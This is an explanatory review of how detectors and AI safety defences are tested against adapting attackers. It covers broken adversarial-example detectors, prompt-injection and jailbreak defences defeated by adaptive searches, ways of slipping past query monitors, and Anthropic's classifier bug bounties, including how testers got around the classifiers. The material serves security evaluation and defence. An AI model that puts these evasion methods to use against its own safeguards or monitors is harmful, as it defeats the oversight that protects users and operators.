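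Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, accept the four strategies but think that fears of gaming are overblown. They name three conditions for disclosure to cause harmful gaming:

- The classifier relies on features that are only loosely tied to what it is really trying to judge.
- People can change those features, at a cost that is worth paying.
- The changes lead to wrong decisions, instead of making people more deserving or correcting the classifier's own mistakes.

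An employer who prefers tall applicants for stocking shelves can say so without inviting gaming, because nobody can change their height. Short applicants could then point out that they are better at filling the lower shelves. A software company that screens applicants by the computer magazines they read is using a weak measure, because anyone can game it by buying a subscription. If it used grades in programming courses instead, it could benefit from disclosing this, because applicants would have a reason to study. Cofone and Strandburg also consider some deception useful. If a classifier is biased against a group, an applicant who hides their membership of it may get the decision they deserved.

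They also warn that makers have their own reasons to exaggerate the threat. If a classifier relies on weak measures, its maker is right that disclosure would lead to gaming. But secrecy also hides the weakness, and the maker could choose better measures instead.

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical version of the argument about applicants who study. An employer judges applicants by two features. One, such as education, makes people more productive and is easier for talented applicants to acquire. The other is merely more common among talented applicants, and anyone can fake it with almost no effort. If the employer publishes the rule, everyone fakes the second feature, so talented applicants can no longer stand out by having it and invest more in education instead. Under a broad set of conditions, the employer ends up with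 better workers than if it had kept the rule secret, sometimes even when the second feature was a very good predictor before everyone faked it. The applicants are often worse off because they bear the burden of the extra education.

The two pairs of law professors mostly consider different cases. Bambauer and Zarsky's couriers can remove an air freshener without becoming less guilty, so all three of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions hold. The conditions generally don't hold for mortgage applicants. Canadian banks publish the measures they use to assess them, such as income and liquid assets, and Cofone and Strandburg say they see no gaming of these measures.

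Cofone and Strandburg are less convincing when they suggest that makers can often safely list a classifier's features if they withhold the weights. A job applicant who gets one chance may not know how to use such a list. But in the experiments on attacker knowledge, an attacker who knew Drebin's features and had a collection of apps could estimate the weights well enough to evade detection.

### Applicants, sellers and malware authors

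The price of opacity is a useful measure when many of the people near the decision boundary deserve to pass and would adapt if they knew how. Examples include loan and job applicants, sellers who want an online marketplace to list their products, and ordinary users whose honest messages look a little like spam.

This argument does not apply to malware authors, who should never pass. In the model, secrecy only turns passes into failures, and failing a malware author is always correct. If everyone subject to the rule is an attacker, hiding it therefore cannot add errors, and the price of opacity is zero or negative. Publishing the rule also cannot encourage malware authors to improve, because the only improvement that would count is to stop writing malware.

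Attackers may also be willing to make bigger changes than honest people are. The public threshold of 7 worked because nobody could move more than 2 points. Suppose undeserving people can move 4 points while deserving people can still move only 2. A public threshold of 7 now lets in the undeserving people between 3 and 5, who make up 20 percent of the population. A threshold of 9 keeps them out but rejects the deserving people between 5 and 7, also 20 percent. Thresholds between 7 and 9 also misclassify 20 percent in total, and all others misclassify more. A secret threshold of 5 would still make no errors if people believed it was 4.5. So a secret threshold can be more accurate than any public one as long as attackers keep guessing wrong, but attackers who can test their guesses soon stop guessing wrong.

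Most detectors judge both honest users and attackers. Suppose that, for every 10,000 messages, publishing a spam filter's rules would let honest senders fix 300 newsletters that the filter now blocks, but would also let spammers get another 500 messages through. Secrecy then prevents 500 errors and causes 300, so the price of opacity (the error rate with secret rules minus the error rate with public rules) is −2 percentage points. But this measure counts every error equally. If losing one newsletter is as bad as letting through five spam messages, the 300 lost newsletters are as bad as 1,500 spam messages, three times the number that secrecy stops, and the filter would do better with public rules.

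## How did tests against adapting attackers become the standard?

The amount of extra spam that gets through after a filter's rules are published depends on how spammers respond, but for a long time most tests of detectors left that response out. A static evaluation runs a detector against a fixed set of known attacks. It takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and it lets a buyer compare two products on the same inputs. But the people who made those attacks had usually never seen the detector. In an adaptive evaluation, the testers study the detector first and then design an attack against it. Researchers came to insist on adaptive evaluation mainly because defences that had done well in weaker tests kept failing in stronger ones.

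### Spam filters and intrusion alarms

Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, complained that security researchers had borrowed their testing methods from fields that have no opponents. They repeated a joke that "the Reuters-21578 data set", a standard collection of news articles, "never tried to evade your classifier". They advised designers of spam filters and intrusion detectors to state a threat model, list the design's assumptions, and then judge the system by the worst result that any feasible attacker could cause.

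One of their examples is an alarm that watches computer logs. It goes off for 75 percent of attacks but also for 50 percent of harmless events. The attacker controls only p, the share of events that are attacks. An operator who always trusts the alarm is wrong with probability

0.25p + 0.5(1 − p),

which approaches 50 percent when attacks are rare. An operator who always ignores it is wrong with probability p. If the operator instead ignores the alarm at random one time in five, the error rate is

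0.2p + 0.8(0.5 − 0.25p) = 0.4,

whatever the attacker does. The operator can therefore promise an error rate of 40 percent without predicting anything about the attacker.

Cárdenas and Baras admitted that such a worst case may be too pessimistic, since a spammer wants to get mail delivered, not to maximise the filter's total errors. A test based on the goal of getting mail delivered is more realistic, but its result can be too favourable if spammers want something else.

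The alarm example is also unusually easy because the attacker chooses only one number. When a detector has thousands of features, testers usually can't calculate the worst case and have to search for it. A poor search finds few successful attacks and makes the detector look strong, and most of the later history is about such searches.

### Ten detectors, three attackers

In 2013, researchers showed that they could make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that people would not notice. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. Attempts to make networks classify these images correctly had little success, so some researchers instead tried to build detectors to recognise and reject them.

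*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors against three attackers. The first did not know a detector was present. The second knew everything about the detector, including its parameters. The third knew the type of detector and how it was trained, but had to develop its attacks on a surrogate.

Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to spot altered pictures of handwritten digits. When the attacker did not know about them, they caught 98 and 98.5 percent of the altered pictures. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and detector into a single function, with "altered" as an eleventh class after the ten digits, and searched for small changes that would make a picture be classed as the wrong digit but not as altered. The search succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger than those needed without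 a detector.

The other detectors did little better. Six of the ten were considerably less effective than their makers believed, even against the attacker who knew nothing. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious rule for scoring an attacker's progress often made a detector look much more robust than it was, so even an adaptive test could be weak.

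Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that an attack designed against a group of weak detectors got past them all with little distortion.

Carlini and Wagner included their first attacker, who was unaware of the defence, only to show that some detectors failed even the easiest test. Some later researchers cited this as a precedent for testing only against unaware attackers. In the 2019 guide to testing defences, Carlini and colleagues write that he and Wagner regret not having been clearer.

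### Defences that hid the gradient

By 2018, researchers routinely tested defences with attacks that follow the gradient, and new defences appeared to withstand them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on gradient masking, which hides a model's weak spots without removing them. Some included a step whose output changes in jumps, so no gradient exists. Others added randomness or used a chain of calculations so long that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large.

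One defence converted the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. The attack its makers designed for this format left the model 50 percent accurate. Athalye and colleagues left the defence unchanged but used a smooth approximation of the conversion to calculate the gradient, and their attack reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence relied on random choices, and its makers had dismissed a stronger attack on them as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over those choices and reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

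They defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh in part. The other two defences both trained the model on altered images. Their claims held up, although one had claimed only about 15 percent accuracy under attack.

The researchers listed five signs that a defence is merely hiding its gradient:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack with black-box access does better than one with white-box access.
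- Some inputs survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random guessing finds successful changes that the gradient attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.

In each case, a weaker attack does better than a stronger one, or extra freedom gains the attacker nothing, which suggests that the stronger attack isn't working properly. The thermometer defence's original results had shown such a sign. A version also trained on altered images was 80 percent accurate against the white-box attack but only 67 percent accurate against images prepared on a different model.

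The absence of all five signs on the list does not prove that a defence is sound, because some defences hide their gradients without showing any of them. Researchers soon began to treat it as proof anyway, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022).

### A checklist, and thirteen defences that had followed the advice

Carlini and colleagues' guide includes a checklist based on these failures. They advise testers to give the attack access to the whole defence, to try at least one attack that does not use gradients, and to check that doubling the number of attack steps no longer helps. Testers should not rely only on the attack used in training, because the model may have learned to resist only that attack. They should also report accuracy on ordinary inputs, since a defence can look strong by rejecting too much.

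The guide also recommends counting success input by input. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. An attacker who tries both can fool the model on all 100, but a tester who reports only the best single attack's success rate, 50 percent, will say that half of the images are safe.

Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow the list mechanically. They wrote that useless defences could satisfy every item and that some of the strongest defences then known did not meet them all.

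A year later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported that nearly all defences were now tested against adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. The researchers chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them with existing techniques. Many teams had tested their defence with an attack that had defeated an earlier one, without considering which attack would suit their own defence.

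Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the makers of one defence seemed to have "done everything right". The defence used one classifier and a separate detector for each class of image. An image classified as a cat also had to pass the cat detector. The makers tested the defence with an attack that first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors at once. Most of that effort was wasted, because an attacker needs to fool only the detector that matches the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed at one wrong class at a time, and the share of images that the defence handled correctly under attack fell from 30 to 11 percent, at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

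The researchers found another failure only by reading the code. The makers of one detector had written their own version of a standard attack and left out a step that keeps the size of each change steady. Their attack succeeded 8.5 percent of the time with one common scoring rule and over 32 percent with another, though results with the two normally differ by a few points. That gap made the researchers suspicious enough to check the code.

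### How far a machine can do the testing

If so many researchers test badly, a standard tool might do better. A month after the paper by Tramèr and colleagues, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. Two follow the gradient using different scoring rules, the third looks for the nearest point where the model's classification changes, and the fourth searches at random without a gradient. An image counts as safe only if all four fail. The variety helps because some models resist one or two of the attacks, but in the tests at least one always worked well.

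*RobustBench* (2020) made AutoAttack the basis of a public ranking. By 2022 the ranking had more than 120 models and showed the AutoAttack result for each one next to the best known figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *VanillaBench* (2026) says RobustBench is still the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind, but criticises it for leaving out undefended models, which hides how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy.

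AutoAttack tailors its input changes to each model but always uses the same method, so it exposes careless claims more reliably than it detects new kinds of flaw. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences.

Language models have since weakened that conclusion. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could break published defences by working from their code. The best agent broke 75 percent of defences written as exercises but only 13 percent of real ones, whose code is much messier. With a stronger model, it broke 54 percent of the exercises and 21 percent of the real defences. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had developed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed every one of more than 30 existing methods,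 though the agents produced no fundamentally new kind of algorithm. The paper argues that any new defence should at least survive attacks of this sort. Such a test is harder to pass than one that uses a fixed tool, and it costs much less than hiring experts.

### An adaptive evaluation, step by step

These studies differ in their details but follow roughly the same procedure.

1. **State the threat model.** For a detector, this should include the false positive rate, since nobody can evade a detector that flags everything. The attack must then stay within the stated limits, or it does not refute the maker's claim.
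2. **Ask why known attacks fail.** The testers run existing attacks, read the code and look for a reason. Switching off parts of the defence helps. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the image-cleaning stage from one defence, they found that the classifier behind it was moderately robust by itself.
3. **Design an attack for this defence.** Usually this means writing one score that covers both the model and its detector, and that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. Simple attacks are better because the testers can see why they fail.
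4. **Spend a real budget.** Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed before it stopped improving. They saw no point in limiting the attacker to a few thousand steps, because a defence that takes ten seconds to beat instead of one is not more robust.
5. **Check the scoring by hand.** An automatic attack may find inputs that earn a high score without doing what the attacker wanted, and an automatic judge may count them as successes.

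If the makers change the defence in response, the testers have to attack the new version too. The best result a defence can get is that serious attempts to break it have failed. For some networks, researchers can prove that changing an input by less than a certain amount will not alter its classification, but such a proof covers only the inputs they checked. In 2019, heuristic defences also seemed far more robust than any with a proof.

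### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to static evaluation. They tested defences on published lists of attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) thought this worse than the state of image research ten years earlier, and tested twelve defences to show why.

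Some of the twelve defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. The rest are meant to stop prompt injections, in which somebody plants instructions in an email or web page so that a model reading it will act against its user. Three of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are separate detectors that screen text, and two rely on a test that is supposed to be hidden from the attacker.

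The researchers used four families of attack: following gradients, training a second language model by trial and error to write attacks, repeatedly keeping and varying the best attacks in a pool, and having people write attacks. For each defence, they picked whichever seemed most promising. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. The rate was 100 percent against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and rose from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection.

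The defences came with different tests, so these figures can't be used to rank them. A fairer comparison comes from simulated office tasks, for which the researchers added seven of the defences, one at a time, to the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack is the benchmark's own fixed template, and the adaptive attack is the evolving search, limited to 800 queries per task.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success |
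|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (hidden test) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

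PIGuard and MELON had perfect scores against static attacks. PIGuard also resisted the adaptive attack better than the others, but the model completed barely half as many ordinary tasks when using it. Detectors that flag so much may resist attacks partly because they also flag harmless inputs, and the researchers doubt that this resistance would last if false positives were reduced to a rate users would accept.

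A static score can also reflect the model instead of the defence. When the researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence. In that test, even a detector that did nothing would have appeared to stop every attack. The adaptive attack succeeded 75 percent of the time without a defence and between 47 and 81 percent with one.

The human attackers came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They saw how the model reacted to each attempt but not which defence was in place, if any. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69 percent. For each scenario, at least one person succeeded. This comparison favours the people because many of them tried each scenario, while the program had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all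 29, one did better than the program, with 75 percent, and two did worse.

Persistence mattered because single attempts usually failed. On each of the six model configurations, at most 2.4 percent of the contestants' submissions against MELON worked.

Checking results by hand also mattered, because automatic scores could be wrong. The trial-and-error attacker once learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, so the higher score was not evidence that the defence had failed. In the contest, the automatic judge made mistakes, so people ruled on disputed entries. Nasr and colleagues say they verified all their attacks manually.

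Their study leaves out systems such as CaMeL, which fix the model's actions before it processes any untrusted text. The researchers skipped these because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, though they add that such systems suit only some tasks and are noticeably less useful. The results therefore show that twelve well-known defences were much weaker than reported, but not that every possible design would be. The researchers still consider detectors worth using because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

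### Results since then

Later studies have mostly found the same gap, although its size depends on the method. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that most defences that had suppressed a static attack let through a meaningful share of adaptive ones. It also reports the problem seen with GPT-5 Mini in Claude Haiku 4.5, where the static attack worked only 0.3 percent of the time with no defence. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), static attacks rarely succeeded against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time. That paper's adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, and its static tests used 420, so part of the difference comes from the choice of cases.

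JBShield failed against an adaptive attack even though its makers had tested it against one. It is a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and scores how harmful a request appears and how much it resembles a jailbreak. It flags the request only if both scores are high. Its makers had modified a known attack to lower the first score and raise the second, and reported a success rate of zero. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, wrote an attack that lowered the harm score while also weakening the model's tendency to refuse. Lowering that one score was enough to avoid being flagged. The attack succeeded 46.2 percent of the time on average over five configurations, and 53.4 percent in the strongest. Recalibrating the detector did not remove the weakness.

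Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that looks for unusual patterns across several layers of the model. They attacked it with full knowledge of its design, and their best attack succeeded 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as much computing. This result is more informative than JBShield's zero because it includes a measure of the attackers' effort. But, as with JBShield, the same people designed both the defence and the attack.

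A defence can also do well against an adapting attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets planted in them, learning from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Checking answers for known secrets is much easier than recognising dangerous content in general, so this result doesn't automatically extend to safety classifiers.

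Systems like CaMeL have not yet faced the same scrutiny. Their developers have run some attacks against them, but most of their main results still come from static benchmarks, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The paper likens their position to that of earlier defences just before researchers broke them.

### Is the attacker realistic?

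Some security researchers think the standard has become unreasonable. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that it gives attackers unrestricted access to a model cut off from the system around it, and requires the model to defend itself alone. They say reviewers reject defences that are not nearly perfect, while accepting attacks that nobody could carry out.

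Their main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the model's parameters and at least 30 percent of the week's access log, or about 24,700 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140. Anyone who could get the rest would probably work in the hospital's IT department and could bypass the detector. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reaches a similar view from a survey of supposedly real attacks, and recommends ordinary security measures as the cheaper remedy.

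Eykholt and colleagues also tested how much it helps a defender to monitor for attacks in progress. They attacked an image classifier trained on altered images. Without monitoring, a gradient attack and a random search each succeeded in all 100 trials, after an average of about 21 and 72 queries. These queries closely resembled one another. With Blacklight, a monitor that raises an alarm when a new query is too similar to a recent one, the attacks succeeded before being detected in only 7 and 13 of the 100 trials.

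An adapting attacker can get around the monitor by sending harmless images between the attack queries. The monitor stored the last 50 queries, and once the attacker inserted more than 35 rounds of harmless ones, the attack succeeded almost every time. Eykholt and colleagues concede this but reply that the extra queries take time and money, that the attacker has to guess how many queries the monitor stores, and that a wrong guess alerts the defender.

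Researchers who favour adaptive testing had already considered monitors like this. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) agreed that the maker of a model on a remote server can do much more than judge each input separately. They designed both a monitor and a new class of attacks meant to evade it. Blacklight, a later monitor, cut the success rate of the best existing black-box attacks to as low as zero, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes. But those attacks were not designed to evade monitoring. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) adapted them to avoid sending similar queries, still using only black-box access, and found four monitoring defences, including Blacklight, highly vulnerable.

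A test can limit what the attacker knows and how many queries they may send, and still let them adapt within those limits. Eykholt and colleagues make a good case for realistic limits, particularly for a detector that runs on its maker's own servers. Their case for assuming that the attacker won't adapt is much weaker, because tests that assumed this have been wrong about image detectors, language-model defences and monitors. Adapting doesn't always take unlimited resources, either. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches typically needed fewer than 50 queries under every defence in the table, although the attacker could see how the system responded, including the detectors' scores.

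Papernot's complaint that research on attacks neglects how much effort they take applies to the standard method. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten and did not study how hard it was. If researchers reported the queries, computing and working time behind each result, they would answer much of the objection without going back to static tests.

### What the method needs from the maker

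These tests depend on disclosure. The makers of all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied had published their code or supplied it on request, and in at least one case the flaw was visible only in the code. When code is missing, outsiders have to rebuild the defence before they can attack it. According to the 2019 guide, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences for the 2018 study as testing them. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask makers to release the exact model they tested and its code.

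Outsiders can still attack a secret detector through its verdicts, as Nasr and colleagues did with Google's Model Armor. A successful attack proves that the detector is weak, but if the attack fails, nobody outside the company can tell whether the detector is strong or the testers missed something they would have seen in the code. In one test of MELON, with Meta's Llama 3.3 as the model, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95 percent when the attacker had its description and code. Unless a detector's maker shares that information with outside testers, only its own staff can measure how often an attacker who has it would succeed.

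## How are detectors red-teamed before release?

Before releasing a detector, some makers invite chosen outsiders to attack it and tell them part of how it works. This is red-teaming, an organised attack made with the maker's consent to find weaknesses. It lets outsiders test a design that the maker keeps from the public. What the maker learns depends on who attacks, what they know, what counts as success, how the maker measures their effort and when they stop. The best-documented case is Anthropic, an AI company that has published results for several generations of the safety classifiers around its Claude models.

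### One method for ten questions

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic tested the first version of its classifiers with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic built them to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier read the user's request, and another read Claude's answer as Claude wrote it and could cut it off.

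About 800 people applied through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties. The researchers invited 405 of them, chosen for their free time, experience and ethical judgement. An estimated 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. They included professors, professional testers of language models and newcomers. Selecting for ethical judgement makes sense when the task is to extract information about weapons, but it excludes the people the classifiers are meant to stop.

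The testers received a description of the system's architecture and ten forbidden questions. They had to find a universal jailbreak, one method that gets past a language model's safeguards on most or all questions in a forbidden field. Sharma and colleagues chose this target because someone without training would need help with many steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. The best tester's success rate at getting detailed answers was 60 percent. If an attacker had the same chance at each step of a ten-step process, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The researchers call their version of this calculation illustrative. It also assumes an attacker who needs help with every step, while a trained chemist might need help with only one.

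To judge a tester's answer, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer the same question and turned its answers into a list of key points. A language model then counted how many of these points the tester's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. The company paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method answered. For most of the programme, testers could try once more after learning which of their answers had passed. A real attacker could not easily get this feedback.

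None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with half the detail of the unguarded model, though nine answered at least seven. At full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful tester answered six across all their reports combined. The headline result, that nobody found a universal jailbreak, depends heavily on how the term is defined. At half detail, the testers found none if a universal jailbreak must answer all ten questions, but nine if it only has to answer seven, which is also a reasonable definition because such a method gets past the safeguards on most of the questions. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

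The grading had weaknesses. Testers who did well often reworded a question until it was almost harmless, or got very long answers that happened to contain many of the listed points. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, and the testers had mainly exploited the grading. One tester seemed at first to have gotten answers to every question, but a software error had displayed up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier flagged the answer. A criminal could have used the same error, which is a good reason to test the whole product and not just the classifier.

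To estimate the testers' effort, the researchers divided each person's log into intervals of fixed length and counted those with any activity. With five-minute intervals, which Anthropic used in a later test, someone who sends queries at 10:01, 10:03 and 10:21 is counted as active for ten minutes, even if they spent the whole twenty minutes on the attack. To correct for this, the researchers paid testers $50 per survey to report their hours and used the replies to adjust the estimate. The result was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though the researchers warn that it may be too high if people overstated their hours. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, and a well-funded attacker could spend much more.

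The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A detector that flags that much is hard to get past, but no company could sell it. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version focused on chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. It stopped over 95 percent of a prepared set of jailbreak attempts, while Claude without a classifier stopped 14 percent. Some of those attempts targeted classifiers in general, but none came from a person adapting to this version. The bounty tested the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate.

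### A week in public

A public challenge in February 2025 partly closed this gap. For a week, anyone could try to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got Claude to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, and they shared $55,000. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, because its inventor had to supply parts of one answer and adjust the method for some questions.

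The attackers got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. As the company says, both conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack, but a real attacker has more than a week.

The dates show how misleading an early stop can be. Anthropic could have ended the challenge after five days and reported no complete success in about 2,600 hours, assuming participants spread their effort evenly. Attackers build on their partial successes, so their chance of a breakthrough can rise as they learn. The prizes may also have contributed to the late success, since the company announced them only on the third day.

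### Thirteen finds against two

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The older design had separate classifiers for requests and answers, and attackers had learned to disguise answers so that they looked harmless without the request. The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. To save computing, they then put a lighter classifier in front of it, which passed on only about 10 percent of traffic. In the final version, the first stage reads the guarded model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computing, and passes on about 5.5 percent.

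Bounty hunters tried to get each version to answer eight questions about the same kinds of weapon. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail. They divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries because some versions were tested much more than others.

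| System | Serious finds | Queries | Finds per million queries | 95% interval | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 0.050% |

The paper gives the rates without the intervals, which follow from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events. If the expected number of finds is μ, the chance of exactly k finds is

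e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

The 95 percent interval for the 13 finds runs from the μ at which 13 or more finds would have a 2.5 percent chance of occurring to the μ at which 13 or fewer would have the same chance. This interval is 6.9 to 22.2, or 10 to 32 per million queries. For the two finds against the exchange classifier, it is 0.24 to 7.2, or 1.1 to 32 per million.

The second interval contains nearly all of the first. Intervals can overlap even when a real difference exists, so it helps to compare the two counts directly. The exchange classifier received 24.5 percent of the combined queries. If both systems had been equally weak, each of the 15 finds would have had a 24.5 percent chance of being against the exchange classifier, and it would have had two or fewer finds about a quarter of the time. Cunningham and colleagues write that the exchange classifier "demonstrated superior robustness", but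 luck could easily explain these counts.

The case for improvement is stronger when the three newer versions are combined, with eight serious finds in 993,000 queries. Without any improvement, a result that good would occur about 4.5 percent of the time. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody had planned to combine the versions before seeing the results. But for the last two versions, testers also got practice questions with their scoring lists and could earn up to $35,000, so each query was probably a harder test than before.

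The calculation also treats each query as a separate trial, but one person may send thousands of queries to develop a single attack, and several of the 13 finds could be variations on one idea. Either would make the true uncertainty larger than the table shows. The versions also protected different models, though the researchers think this mattered little. They excluded queries from users whom the classifiers refused 5 percent of the time or less, because some people seemed to be using the free access for other purposes.

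Time gives a less consistent ranking than queries. Red-teamers made only one serious find against the final system, and it took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues stress that this is longer than the quickest serious find against any other version, but the quickest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find even if the systems are equally strong. Serious finds against the two-stage version took longer on average, at 33 hours.

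The efficiency gains are much more certain. The final system's classifiers use 3.5 percent as much computing as the older pair, and they flagged 0.05 percent of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. The red-teaming gives some reason to think that Anthropic did not weaken protection to achieve these gains, but one find in 198,000 queries is too little to settle it.

### When nobody finds anything

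In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no one found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that got answers to all eight questions at half detail. If the expected number of such finds is μ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5 percent when μ is about 3. Finding none therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above 3 per 1,736 hours, or about one every 580 hours. At that maximum rate, a thousand people who each tried for 40 hours would find about 70 universal jailbreaks in their combined 40,000 hours.

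The same formula gives a stopping rule. To claim with 95 percent confidence that testers will find fewer than one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, a maker needs about 3,000 hours of testing without one. If a tester succeeds in hour 2,500 and the maker repairs the detector, the count must restart, because the earlier hours tested a different detector. Makers under pressure to release will seldom want to wait that long, but they can at least publish the rate that their hours of testing rule out.

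Testers could plausibly have found no method that got answers to all eight questions against the final system, even if it were no better than the original pair of classifiers. They found four such methods against the original pair, in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 such methods on average and none about 32 percent of the time.

The two-stage version has the better record in the bounty. Despite 569,000 queries, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in detail. If the same standard of detail applied to both systems, the older system's rate would have produced 3.3 such methods on average, with only a 4 percent chance of none. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though this took substantial effort and automated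 tools.

The bounty's 4 percent figure can still be right even though the experts succeeded, because it covers only people like the bounty hunters, working under the bounty's rules. No formula extends it to people with other skills and tools. More hours from the same crowd would have narrowed the interval without revealing what the experts could do. A maker with money for another thousand hours of testing will often learn more by hiring a different kind of attacker.

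### What Anthropic gave government testers

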